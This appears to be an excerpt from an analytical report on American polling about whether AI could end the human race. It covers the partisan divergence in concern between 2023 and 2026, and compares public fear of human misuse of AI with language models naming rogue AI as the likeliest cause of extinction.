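YouGov's polling on whether AI will end the human race provides the longest comparison that uses one question. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The comparison between the two groups is valid, but the readings are three years apart, so it can't isolate the effect of the warnings. The rise was probably not steady, since MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a figure of 36% for all adults in late 2024, ten points lower than in YouGov's April 2023 poll.

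The partisan divide was visible before September. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Rutgers found that Democrats were more confident than Republicans in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, but less confident by August 2026. After the warnings, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Politico's broader measure showed a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

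What people have learned about machines doesn't easily explain this pattern. Liberals and conservatives saw the same AI systems improve between 2023 and 2026, so if greater competence simply made people more afraid, concern should have risen in both groups. Politics is a more natural explanation. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, which may reassure his supporters and alarm his opponents. The polls don't test this, and liberals and conservatives may also differ in how much they use AI or what they read about it.

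### Rogue machines or dangerous people

Quinnipiac's September poll also shows that concern about human survival is not necessarily fear of rogue AI. When asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% who were concerned about a threat to human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments. Because the question forced a choice, people in the larger group may also have feared autonomous agents, but less.

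The language models in Kauk's study gave almost the opposite answer. They named rogue AI as the most likely cause of extinction or disempowerment in 88% of their answers, and almost never named malicious use. The two questions are different, since a criminal with an AI system could do humanity great harm without coming close to ending it. A person could give Quinnipiac the majority's answer and also think rogue AI is the most likely cause of extinction, without contradiction.
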